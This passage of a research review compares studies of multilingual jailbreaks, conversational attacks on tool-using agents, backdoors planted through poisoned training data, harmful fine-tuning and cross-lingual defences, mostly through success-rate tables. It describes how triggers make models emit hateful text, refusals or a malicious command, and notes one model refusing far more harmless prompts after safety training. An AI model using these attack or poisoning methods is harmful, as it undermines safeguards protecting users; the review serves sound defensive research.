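| Model | Untranslated | Italian | Turkish | Only the harmful parts in Turkish | Turkish, Farsi and Khmer mixed |
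|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.0 | 46.9 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.4 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 53.5 | 60.4 | 69.1 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 45.7 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 84.4 | 72.9 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 14.1 | 32.1 | 6.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 67.7 | 40.6 | 21.6 | 55.2 | 13.3 |
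| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 57.2 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.7 |

Translation into Turkish lowered the average success rate across the nine models from 59.5 to 46.8 per cent, but the effect varied widely between models. Success rose in five models, by as much as 15.6 points, and fell in four, by as much as 46.3. *PHANTOM* concludes that translation makes a model more vulnerable only while the model can still understand the attack. Many of these attacks rely on role-play or convoluted reasoning, which a model has to follow for the attack to work. The mixture of Turkish, Farsi and Khmer reduced success in eight of the nine models.

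The prompts with only the harmful parts in Turkish help distinguish poor comprehension from a tendency to refuse unfamiliar languages by default. When most of the text stayed in its original language, Kimi-VL's rate recovered from 21.6 to 55.2 per cent and GLM's from 62.0 to 80.2. A model that refused in response to harmful Turkish words would not have shown this recovery, but one that refused only when the whole prompt was unfamiliar might have.

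A bad translation can lower a jailbreak's success rate, as can a model's poor knowledge of the language. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), success rates in automated conversations correlated with three measures of translation quality, at 0.87, 0.91 and 0.92. The paper attributes the low rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to translations that garbled the request, not to better safeguards. The correlation cannot prove this, because the target model often also handles badly the languages that translation software handles badly.

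The paper's tests with native speakers are more informative because they compare translators within one language. Success rates varied between translators, and the best in each language did substantially better than the automated system. Some of that advantage may have come from having people run the conversations. In English, where nobody had to translate, human attackers still succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the automated system.

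Other attacks seem to depend less on the choice of language. *IndicJR* (2026) reports that English attack prompts tested on South Asian languages had average success rates from about 59 per cent in Nepali and Odia to about 70 per cent in Urdu and Hindi. Prompts that impose a format on the answer transferred better than prompts that rely on instructions. A demand for a particular format may translate better than a persuasive argument because it depends less on tone and phrasing. The percentages are success rates in the unseen languages, not differences from English, so they show that the attacks work there but not how much effectiveness they lost in the transfer.

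Attacks on newer commercial models can succeed less often in another language than in English. According to *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time in English and 11.2 per cent in Spanish. For Pixtral Large, an image-reading model from the French company Mistral, the rates were 50.5 and 32.0 per cent. Attacks that used persuasive language were less effective in Spanish than in English, but attacks with explicit images were more effective. A single English-to-Spanish difference for each model would average these opposite effects. The ranking of models by vulnerability also differed between the two languages, so a developer could not derive the Spanish ranking by adjusting every English rate by the same amount.

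Different people rated the English and Spanish answers, so stricter Spanish-speaking raters could have lowered all the Spanish rates. But a general difference in strictness would not make one type of attack look weaker and another stronger.

### Plans made in English for attacks on agents

An attacker in a conversation can rephrase a clumsily translated request and try again, which is not possible with a fixed prompt. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studies such conversational attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The automated system used in the study first plans how to divide a harmful task into steps. A second model then talks to the agent and adapts its messages when the agent refuses or misunderstands. An attack succeeds if the agent completes every step.

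The system planned its strategies in English and carried them out in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each prompt, it could try up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each. The 176 prompts covered only 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. The table gives success rates in per cent and, in percentage points, the gap between English and the average of the other six languages.

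| Target model | English | Average of the other six | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85.2 | 85.1 | 80.1 (Telugu) | 89.2 (French) | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.3 | 49.4 | 46.6 (Chinese, Urdu) | 52.8 (Hindi) | −5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.2 (Chinese) | 68.8 (Urdu) | −4.6 |

English had the lowest success rate on both commercial models, but the differences were small compared with those for the adversarial prompt on GPT-4o. Talokar and colleagues conclude that lower-resource languages do not consistently make agents easier to misuse. Poor ability in those languages does not seem to be hiding a larger effect, because on harmless tasks each model's score in every language was within about 8 points of its English score, and usually much closer.

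Ten attempts can conceal differences that would be visible after one, so Talokar and colleagues also compared how quickly the attacks succeeded. They borrowed a method from medical statistics that estimates the hazard, here the chance that a strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones failed:

hazard in a test language = hazard in English × exp(β)

The English hazard can differ between harmful tasks, so a few difficult tasks do not distort the comparison. If exp(β) is 0.5, each new strategy is half as likely to succeed as in English.

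For Telugu on Qwen3-Next, the 95 per cent interval for exp(β) was 0.44 to 0.74. The final success rates differ by only 5 points, but each strategy was considerably less likely to work in Telugu than in English. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded faster in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. Language therefore probably has some effect, but its direction depends on the model.

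Which language appears more vulnerable can also depend on the measure. The AgentHarm score gives an agent partial credit for completing steps of a task, such as calling the right tools in the right order. By that measure, Qwen3-Next was slightly more helpful to attackers in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6). The agent sometimes used the tools but failed to produce what the attacker wanted, which raised its score without counting as a successful attack.

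To check whether planning in English had weakened the attacks, Talokar and colleagues repeated the experiment with strategies written in the test language. These are the AgentHarm scores:

| Target model and test language | Planned in English | Planned in the test language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, French | 67.1 | 68.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Next, Hindi | 73.4 | 71.2 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-Next, Telugu | 71.1 | 69.0 | −2.1 |
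| Gemini 3 Flash, French | 46.3 | 47.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Hindi | 48.7 | 47.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Telugu | 46.6 | 44.5 | −2.1 |

No score changed by more than 2.2 points, and four of the six were lower with native planning. Comparable scores in the paper have margins of about 4 to 6 points, so a small advantage for either method could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

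This is good evidence that a plan made in English works about as well as one made in the test language. It is weaker evidence about finished attacks, because only the plan came from English. The model talking to the agent wrote its messages in the test language and revised them in response to the agent's answers. These messages could also differ a lot from their English counterparts. For the same step, their average embedding similarity to English was 0.75 in French and 0.51 in Telugu, though the embedding model may represent Telugu less well, which would exaggerate the difference.

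On GPT-5.1, 77.3 per cent of the prompts worked in at least one of the seven languages, compared with 52.8 per cent in Hindi, the most successful single language. Some of this increase may come from extra attempts, because using ten strategies in each of seven languages gives the attacker up to seventy attempts, compared with ten in one language. A fair comparison would allow seventy attempts in English, which would show how much of the increase comes from changing language and how much from making more attempts.

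GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from late 2025, and multilingual results for later commercial models are harder to find. *PHANTOM* includes attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but its translation test covers only the open-weight models.

### Optimising text over several languages

None of these experiments optimises a text attack jointly over several languages and then tests it in others, as Liu and colleagues did with speech. Published examples appear to be scarce, and a short literature search found none. It is therefore unknown whether optimising a jailbreak prompt over more languages would improve its transfer as much as it did for adversarial noise.

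The closest work optimises text in each language separately. For the master's thesis *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks*, Jacobsen (2025) ran native attacks in thirteen languages on two small, now old models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. In English, 24 per cent of the attacks succeeded on Llama 2 and 68 per cent on Vicuna. None of the 32 Danish or 33 Afrikaans attacks on Llama 2 succeeded.

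These native attacks would be a poor baseline for measuring transfer. Llama 2 never replied in Danish to the Danish attacks, so the optimisation may have struggled to obtain any Danish answer, harmful or not. An English attack that succeeded in even a few Danish cases would beat the native one without having transferred well. The Vicuna results also give little reason to expect related languages to behave alike. In Jacobsen's classification, the most common outcome was success in Swedish, failure in Norwegian and an ambiguous answer in Danish.

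A text version of the speech experiment would have to keep the optimised wrapper identical in every language and translate only the request. The translated request without the wrapper would be the baseline in each language, and any increase in attack success above it would come from a wrapper optimised without using that language.

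## Training data poisoned in one language and triggered in others

An attacker who gets altered examples into the training data changes the model itself, which an adversarial prompt, image or recording does not do, and can then misuse the model with inputs that look ordinary. The usual attack of this kind is a backdoor. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model is trained to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds a short phrase, the trigger, to some of the training questions and changes their answers to the ones the user suggests. After training, the model gives the user's suggested answer to nearly every question that contains the phrase. It still answers about 88 per cent of the other questions correctly, the same as without the attack.

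The seen languages here are those with poisoned training examples. The training data often includes the unseen languages too, but only in clean examples.

An evaluator can test the backdoor in an unseen language with either the original trigger or a translation of it. The original trigger shows only whether the misbehaviour carries over to text in another language, while a translated trigger also shows whether the model responds to a phrase that never appeared in the poisoned data.

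### A translated trigger in twelve languages

The first broad test used translated triggers. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained BLOOM 7.1B, an open multilingual model from 2022, to follow instructions in twelve languages, with 5,000 examples in each. They poisoned 20 per cent of the examples in one or two languages, which is 1.7 or 3.3 per cent of all the data. The trigger was a short, harmless sentence at the end of the instruction. They tried four kinds of misbehaviour: a fixed hateful sentence in English, a refusal in English, a refusal in the user's language, and an answer containing the name of a defunct airline.

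Poisoning a single language made the hateful sentence appear in over 99 per cent of triggered cases in that language, but the attack transferred inconsistently to other languages. Poisoning Spanish and Indonesian together worked better. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for each language, and the seen–unseen gap in percentage points.

| Misbehaviour | Seen: Spanish, Indonesian | Unseen: English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese | Unseen: German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai | Gap, all ten unseen |
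|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 100.0 | 96.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| Refusal in English | 99.9 | 99.6 | 39.8 | 30.2 |
| Refusal in the user's language | 99.6 | 85.3 | 12.7 | 50.6 |
| Airline name | 100.0 | 99.1 | 1.2 | 49.8 |

The gap of nearly 50 points for the airline name is an average that doesn't match the result in any of these languages. The attack transferred almost perfectly to five of them and hardly at all to the other five. According to He and colleagues, the latter five were missing from BLOOM's original training data. BLOOM's exposure to them came mainly from the 5,000 clean instruction examples in each language.

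Poisoning a second language also doubled the number of poisoned examples, from 1,000 to 2,000, so the improvement may not come only from using more languages. A fairer test would compare poisoning 20 per cent of the examples in one language with poisoning 10 per cent in each of two languages.

On clean inputs, the poisoned models scored about as well as an unpoisoned model across four multilingual benchmarks. Most scores fell by less than 2 points, if at all. The largest fall was 3.7 points, on a Thai test where even the unpoisoned model did little better than guessing. These benchmarks show that BLOOM kept its abilities, but they would not show whether a model had started refusing ordinary requests. Detecting that requires measuring, in every language, how often the model misbehaves without the trigger.

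He and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using data in one language at a time. The attack was meant to make the models reply with a refusal in the user's language. When they poisoned Thai, the attack's average success rate in the other languages was 3.7 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 95.0 per cent on GPT-4o. They conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The difference between the two GPT models supports this. The comparison with BLOOM is less clear, because the GPT models received no clean examples in the unseen languages, which might have counteracted the attack.

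The paper also reports an average success rate of 99 per cent across 26 languages on GPT-4o, but this comes from a different test. The instruction and trigger were always in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and only the requested answer was in another language. The result shows that the misbehaviour can appear in many output languages, not that the trigger works in 26 languages.

The attack's success rate on GPT-4o stayed above 95 per cent when the trigger was reworded in four ways. He et al. infer that the attack depends on the trigger's meaning. However, GPT-4o may have learned to refuse any instruction that ends with an irrelevant remark, which would also carry over to other languages. Ending the instruction with a different irrelevant remark would test this.

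They also tried using the topic of sport as the trigger. On BLOOM, the hateful sentence appeared in 78 per cent of German cases and 98.5 per cent of Japanese ones, compared with 0 and 8 per cent when the trigger was a translated sentence. But the sports examples came from a collection of news stories, while the clean examples were general instructions. BLOOM may have learned to react to news of any kind, so news stories on other subjects would be a useful control.

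### One trigger word in six languages

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) found much less consistent transfer in *Char-mander 2 Use mBackdoor!*, a study of text classification. They trained three models, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, to rate the toxicity of sentences on a four-level scale. The data covered English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi, with 4,000 training sentences in each. For each attack, they added a trigger to 600, 800 or 1,000 sentences in one language and changed their labels from neutral to toxic. They then tested the same trigger in all six languages.

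The paper's averages include the poisoned language, which hides how little some attacks transferred. One attack that poisoned Aya's Hindi training data had an average success rate of 14.9 per cent across the six languages, but the rate was 86.4 per cent in Hindi and only 0.6 per cent across the other five. The table separates the poisoned language (seen) from the others (unseen) and averages the results over attacks that poison each of the six languages in turn. The last column gives accuracy on clean inputs in the poisoned language. All figures are percentages.

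| Model | Trigger | Poisoned share of all data | Seen | Unseen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Rare string | 2.5 | 73.4 | 2.3 | 77.5 |
| Aya | Rare string | 3.3 | 74.8 | 1.2 | 74.2 |
| Aya | Rare string | 4.2 | 74.6 | 0.9 | 61.1 |
| Aya | Company name | 4.2 | 76.3 | 0.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama | Rare string | 2.5 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama | Rare string | 3.3 | 55.6 | 10.9 | 58.1 |
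| Llama | Rare string | 4.2 | 88.0 | 8.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama | Company name | 4.2 | 92.2 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemma | Rare string | 2.5 | 96.0 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemma | Rare string | 3.3 | 97.5 | 66.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemma | Rare string | 4.2 | 89.2 | 13.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma | Company name | 4.2 | 98.9 | 14.5 | 62.3 |

The backdoor barely transferred across languages on Aya, but often did on Gemma. With 2.5 per cent of the data poisoned, all in English, Gemma gave the attacker's label in at least 92 per cent of triggered cases in every other language. At the same poisoning rate, the attack seldom worked on Llama even in the poisoned language, so Llama's gap of 18.8 points, the smallest in the table, does not indicate good transfer.

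Transfer also depended on direction. At the same poisoning level, an attack on Gemma through poisoned Portuguese data worked in 99.8 per cent of German cases, while one through German data worked in 30 per cent of Portuguese cases. The difference was larger between English and Hindi. An attack through English data worked in 92.4 per cent of Hindi cases, but one through Hindi data worked in 0.4 per cent of English cases.

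Gemma's average transfer fell from 66.4 to 13.8 per cent when the poisoned share rose from 3.3 to 4.2 per cent, and most of the remaining transfer came from attacks through Portuguese. The extra poison may not have caused the drop, because Beniwal and colleagues tried a range of training settings, including two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, and do not say which settings produced each result. The unpoisoned Gemma had an average clean accuracy of only 59.4 per cent, lower than several poisoned versions, which also suggests that some training runs went better than others.

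Another problem is that the gap in attack success between the poisoned language and the others may be overstated. Aya may have learned, in part, to call sentences in the poisoned language toxic whether or not they contained the trigger, which would raise the success rate in that language but not in the others. Without poisoning, Aya's clean accuracy averaged 79.2 per cent. At the highest poisoning level, it fell to 61.1 per cent in the poisoned language but hardly changed in the others. Half of the test sentences were toxic, so a model that called everything toxic would score 50 per cent. The share of untriggered neutral sentences that Aya called toxic would show how much of the gap to subtract.

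### Which differences explain the disagreement

Translating the trigger cannot explain why TuBA transferred better than the attack by Beniwal and colleagues. When He and colleagues used the English trigger unchanged in all twelve languages, average success rose above 95 per cent for three of the four kinds of misbehaviour, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. Beniwal and colleagues used identical triggers throughout, which should have given their attack an advantage.

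Model size is also an unlikely explanation, since the main models in both studies had between 7 and 8 billion parameters. Size may matter over a wider range, because the attack's average success at producing refusals in the user's language nearly doubled between the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM and the 7.1-billion-parameter one.

The two studies also used overlapping amounts of poison. Beniwal and colleagues altered 15 to 25 per cent of one language's examples, and He and colleagues usually altered 20 per cent. The number of altered examples may matter more than their share, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues, but the numbers were also similar, at 600 to 1,000 in one study and 1,000 to 2,000 in the other. On BLOOM, altering five per cent of the Spanish and Indonesian examples, or 500 in total, was enough for an average success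 rate above 40 per cent with the hateful sentence.

The choice of model explains more of the difference between the two studies. With the same trigger and the same share of poisoned data, transfer averaged 1.2 per cent on Aya and 66.4 per cent on Gemma. Gemma also averaged 95 per cent across twelve languages for three kinds of misbehaviour in He and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3 averaged below 12 per cent for the hateful sentence and the English refusal, partly because it often produced them in the user's language and the scoring rule required English. In both studies, therefore, backdoors transferred between languages more readily in Gemma than in Llama. The results would look less contradictory if both studies had tested BLOOM and Aya.

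Neither study can separate the effect of the task from that of the training method. The task could matter because the hateful sentence appears in no clean example, whereas "toxic" is the correct label for many clean examples in every language. Those examples keep teaching the model to judge by content. The training methods also differed. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while He and colleagues followed a standard recipe that updates all the weights. Training Gemma on both tasks with both methods, using the same trigger and languages, would show which matters.

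Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tried to repeat the TuBA result in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found no transfer between languages. They poisoned English or Chinese data for three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, aiming to make the models insert a brand name. All 24 cross-language tests had a success rate of 0 per cent. But on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the English attack worked in at most 1 per cent of English cases, so there was almost no working attack to transfer. The Chinese attacks are better evidence against transfer, because they worked far more often in Chinese.

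### Harmful fine-tuning without a trigger

An attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests does not need a trigger. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in one language. They then sent the models harmful requests in several languages, counting an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. These are the results in per cent for Qwen2 after training on English examples:

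| | English (seen) | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Harmful answers after | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Knowledge test before | 67.3 | 64.5 | 61.7 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| Knowledge test after | 69.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 42.0 | 51.1 |

The gap after training is 5.5 points. Subtracting the baseline rates widens it to 10.1 points, because Qwen2 already gave some harmful answers in the unseen languages before training. Part of the remaining gap may come from poorer comprehension, since Qwen2's score on the knowledge test fell by 8.5 points in Bengali. Training on Chinese examples did more damage in English than in Chinese.

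Poppi and colleagues attribute the transfer to safety-related parameters that the languages share. Whatever the mechanism, this is a general loss of safety training, not a backdoor. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the bad behaviour depends on a particular condition in the input. A backdoor attack has to teach the model both a new behaviour and when to use it, and both have to carry over to the unseen language. Harmful fine-tuning only has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, so its wide spread across languages does not imply that backdoors will spread equally well. Harmful fine-tuning is also easier to detect, because ordinary harmful test prompts will expose it, whereas a backdoor can stay hidden until someone happens to use the trigger.

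Li and colleagues trained models to run a malicious command when a trigger appeared, using equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ran the command on every clean task as well, so a test that used only triggered inputs would have wrongly recorded a perfect backdoor.

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, separately in each of nine languages. They tested each model with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its training data. After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Non-English training generally made it comply less often in English, so an English-only safety test would have missed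 the increase.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently. Training it in any of the nine languages made it comply more often in English, but training it in five of the eight non-English languages did not make it comply more often in the language used for training. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a related 2025 result in which Upadhayay and Behzadan weakened models' safety training by using harmless data to teach them new or invented languages.

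These results complicate the comparison between seen and unseen languages, because some of the change after harmful fine-tuning may come from fine-tuning itself. A suitable control would be to train the same model on 100 harmless examples in the same language. For Qwen2, the harmful content probably accounts for most of the effect, because the rates rose so far after so little training.

### What the gap measures when training changes the model

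For an altered recording or image, the seen–unseen gap measures how differently a fixed model responds to the same file in different languages. When the attacker alters the training data, the gap measures how far learning in one language changes behaviour in another. A standard approximation makes this precise. If a model takes one small training step on a poisoned example in a seen language s, its loss on the same misbehaviour in an unseen language u changes by about:

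change in L_u ≈ −η ∇L_s · ∇L_u

Here η is the size of the step, and ∇L_s and ∇L_u are the gradients of the loss in each language with respect to the model's weights. Training the misbehaviour in Spanish also trains it in Vietnamese if the gradients point in similar directions, but has no effect on Vietnamese if they are at right angles. Clean Vietnamese examples in the training data also update the weights, which may strengthen or counteract the effect.

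The gap therefore depends on the training data and method as well as on the model and the attack. The same model could have a small gap after training on poisoned Spanish alone and a large one after training on poisoned Spanish mixed with clean Vietnamese.

Beniwal and colleagues calculated each success rate from 500 triggered sentences, so a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. That margin applies to one trained model and does not cover how much the rate would change if they retrained it with a different random seed or selection of poisoned examples. Hawkins and colleagues, by contrast, trained every model with three random seeds for each language. Repeating the Gemma attacks in the same way, with fixed training settings, would show whether more poison really reduces transfer.

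## Defences trained in some languages and tested in others

A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests in some languages would like it to refuse them in other languages too. An evaluator can test this by applying the held-out design to the defence instead of the attack. The seen languages are now those the developer used to build the defence, and the evaluator attacks the model in both seen and unseen languages. If, after the defence is added, attacks succeed as rarely in the unseen languages as in the seen ones, the protection has spread.

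Because models start out safer in some languages than in others, a low success rate after training may owe little to the defence. A fairer measure is the share of successful attacks that the defence removes:

share removed = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models in 44 languages and tested them in 60. Training data was hard to produce because language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. They therefore had a model replace the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The resulting template is harmless, so the model will translate it and can then fill in the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with innocent words gives a matching harmless prompt, which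 can be used to test whether a model has started refusing too much.

The harmful test prompts were of two kinds. Translated prompts have generic words in the blanks, while culturally localised prompts name groups, events or institutions from the places where the language is spoken. In a check on two models, with the wording otherwise fixed, both kinds succeeded about equally often, but they exposed different failures, since fewer than half of the requests that worked in either form worked in both.

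The training prompts came from 2,000 English originals in the public collection WildGuardMix, and the test prompts came from 200 in HarmBench, also public, so the test requests were new to the defence. So were 16 of the test languages. Neuwinger and colleagues first trained the models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other. They compared trained and held-out languages for three of the models. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, excluding English.

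| Model and test | 43 trained languages, before | After | Share removed | 16 held-out languages, before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, translated | 10.2 | 1.1 | 89 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 79 |
| Olmo 3 7B, translated | 24.3 | 2.8 | 88 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translated | 16.0 | 2.0 | 88 | 16.0 | 2.1 | 87 |
| Apertus 8B, localised | 10.5 | 0.1 | 99 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 99 |
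| Llama 3.1 8B, localised | 14.0 | 0.7 | 95 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 88 |

The localised averages cover only 15 held-out languages, and the trained version of Olmo has no localised results.

Most of the protection spread to the held-out languages. Trained and held-out languages still differ by at most 1.2 points, which may be too small for an automatic judge to measure. When Neuwinger and colleagues had other models rescore a sample of the answers, differences of less than two points did not always keep their direction.

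On Apertus, the difference comes mostly from Hausa, where attack success fell only from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent, and Zulu, where it fell only from 12.4 to 9.7. Without those two, the held-out average would be 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.1 in the trained languages. A shortage of text in African languages cannot be the whole reason, because success in Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili, which were in the training data, fell from between 14 and 32 per cent to less than 1.5. Training in Swahili also evidently did little for Zulu, although the two languages are related.

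Relatedness made little difference for the other held-out languages either. Nine of them have a close relative in the training data, as Bosnian has Croatian and Urdu has Hindi, while Armenian, Basque, Georgian, Irish and Welsh have none. After training, translated attacks succeeded an average of 1.4 per cent of the time in both groups on Apertus and 1.7 per cent in both on Llama. On Olmo, the rates were 3.3 per cent for languages with a close relative and 2.9 per cent for those without. The 44 training languages may already be varied enough that including a close relative adds nothing.

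Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent after training, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. One possible explanation is that Olmo was at first too weak in Amharic to answer harmful requests (safety-by-failure), and that the helpful answers in the training data taught it to respond before it learned when to refuse. Comparing its answers to harmless Amharic questions before and after training would test this.

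Some of Olmo's improvement may also come from refusing more prompts in general, whether or not they are harmful. Outside English, it refused 2.7 per cent of the benign twins before training and 19.8 per cent afterwards. Apertus's refusal rate on them fell from 10.3 to 6.3 per cent, and Llama's hardly changed. All three models lost between 7 and 16 points on a test of school mathematics.

Neuwinger and colleagues did not train an English-only version on the same amount of data. Their results therefore show that protection extended to languages outside the training set, but not how many of the 44 training languages were needed for this.

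Another table in the paper gives results for eight open models as their developers released them, and marks the same 16 languages as held out. For these models, the mark shows only that the new training set excludes those languages, not which languages the developers used for safety training. On Apertus v1.5 8B, for example, translated attacks succeeded in about 1.8 per cent of cases in the unmarked languages and 3.8 per cent in the marked ones. This gap is wider than any that remained after the training experiment on translated prompts, but it is a baseline difference unrelated to holding languages out.

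The table is more useful for comparing English with all the other languages together. On templates filled with harmful words, Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers in 0.2 per cent of English cases and 13.7 per cent of translated ones. Qwen3.5 27B's rate stayed below 0.5 per cent in both, and Llama 3.3 70B's was higher in English (8.0 per cent) than in translation (5.3 per cent).

### Translated copies and other shortcuts

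A defence can also sit outside the model, as a detector that reads each prompt and blocks suspected jailbreaks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, built one called MLJailDe and tested it with some languages left out of its training. It uses DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and its training objective has two parts:

L = λ × L_group + (1 − λ) × L_class

L_class penalises wrong labels. L_group pulls the representations of jailbreak prompts together, whatever their language, and pushes them away from those of benign prompts. The weight λ was 0.55.

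Jiang and colleagues built their dataset by translating 300 jailbreak and 300 benign prompts from English into ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked prompts that were jailbreaks) with recall (the share of jailbreaks the detector blocked). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Languages left out of training | F1 |
|---|---|
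| None | 0.985 |
| One, average over the ten languages | 0.971 |
| Three | above 0.972 |
| Six | above 0.958 |
| All ten (tested on these and English) | 0.191 |

The first score comes from the best of five training runs, which averaged 0.973. Leaving out one language therefore barely lowered the average score, although the score for Burmese was only 0.877.

Translated data can make this kind of test too easy. If an evaluator translates every prompt and then splits the data at random, the Bengali version of a jailbreak may land in the training set and its Tamil version in the test set. The detector would then only need to recognise a prompt it had already learned. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 60 of the English prompts before translating anything. The recall figures for single languages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with a test that used only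 the 30 jailbreaks among those 60.

Other shortcuts remain possible. Jailbreak prompts often circulate in slightly edited copies, so a random split can put one variant in the training set and another in the test set. Splitting the data by prompt family would prevent this. Many jailbreaks are also much longer than ordinary requests, and translation preserves this difference, along with numbers, layout and untranslated names.

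The choice of encoder makes such shortcuts more plausible. Jiang and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa pretrained mainly on English text, yet the detector scored 0.983 in Tamil when Tamil was left out of its training. It is unlikely to have reached that score from the meaning of the prompts alone. Testing it on harmless prompts that are long and elaborately formatted would show how much it relies on appearance.

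One missed jailbreak changes recall by 3.3 percentage points. The same 60 prompts appear in every language, so ten good scores are much weaker evidence than good scores on ten separate tests.

### Defences built from English alone

When Jiang and colleagues trained MLJailDe only on English, it caught about 35 of the 330 jailbreak prompts in the test, for an F1 of 0.191. Since 30 of the 330 were in English, it may have caught nearly all of those and almost nothing else. English data was not the only cause, because the same encoder reached an F1 of 0.635 when trained on English without MLJailDe's extra objectives. Those objectives group English jailbreaks together, which may have tied the detector more closely to English. Adding plain translations to MLJailDe's training data, with no quality checks, raised its F1 to 0.967.

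Adversarial training gives a less clear-cut comparison. Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat. Their method searches for changes to the model's internal activity that would make it answer a harmful request, and trains it to refuse despite those changes. Further training on ordinary conversations then helps preserve its general abilities. They used English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, and held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. These are average attack success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for each language:

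| Version of Llama 2 | Six training languages | Three held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training in English only | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Multilingual, with English conversations | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Multilingual, with translated conversations | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Dunca and colleagues report that multilingual training cut attack success in the training languages by 71 per cent compared with the English-only version. In their results, however, 71 per cent is the average over all nine languages, and only for the version with English conversations. That version cut attack success by 67 per cent in the training languages and 78 per cent in the held-out ones.

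With translated conversations, the cut in the held-out languages was only 23 per cent. Dunca and colleagues suspect that poor machine translation was the reason. If they are right, whether protection spread depended largely on the quality of the translations used in training, which has nothing to do with harmful requests.

All these percentages are based on very few answers. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, and attacks on the original model succeeded in only 0.4 to 5.9 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Dunca and colleagues ran their automatic judge 20 times, which reduces noise in the judging but adds no prompts. English-only training appeared to make the model less safe in English, but the rise in attack success from 4.7 to 7.0 per cent is a difference of about two answers. In Swahili and Amharic, where the judge was inaccurate, the starting rates were too low for any benefit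 to be visible.

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, avoided training altogether. Their codebook is a list of 13,811 harmful English prompts, each converted into a vector by an embedding model that already handles many languages. For a new prompt x, the detector calculates:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all vectors c in the codebook

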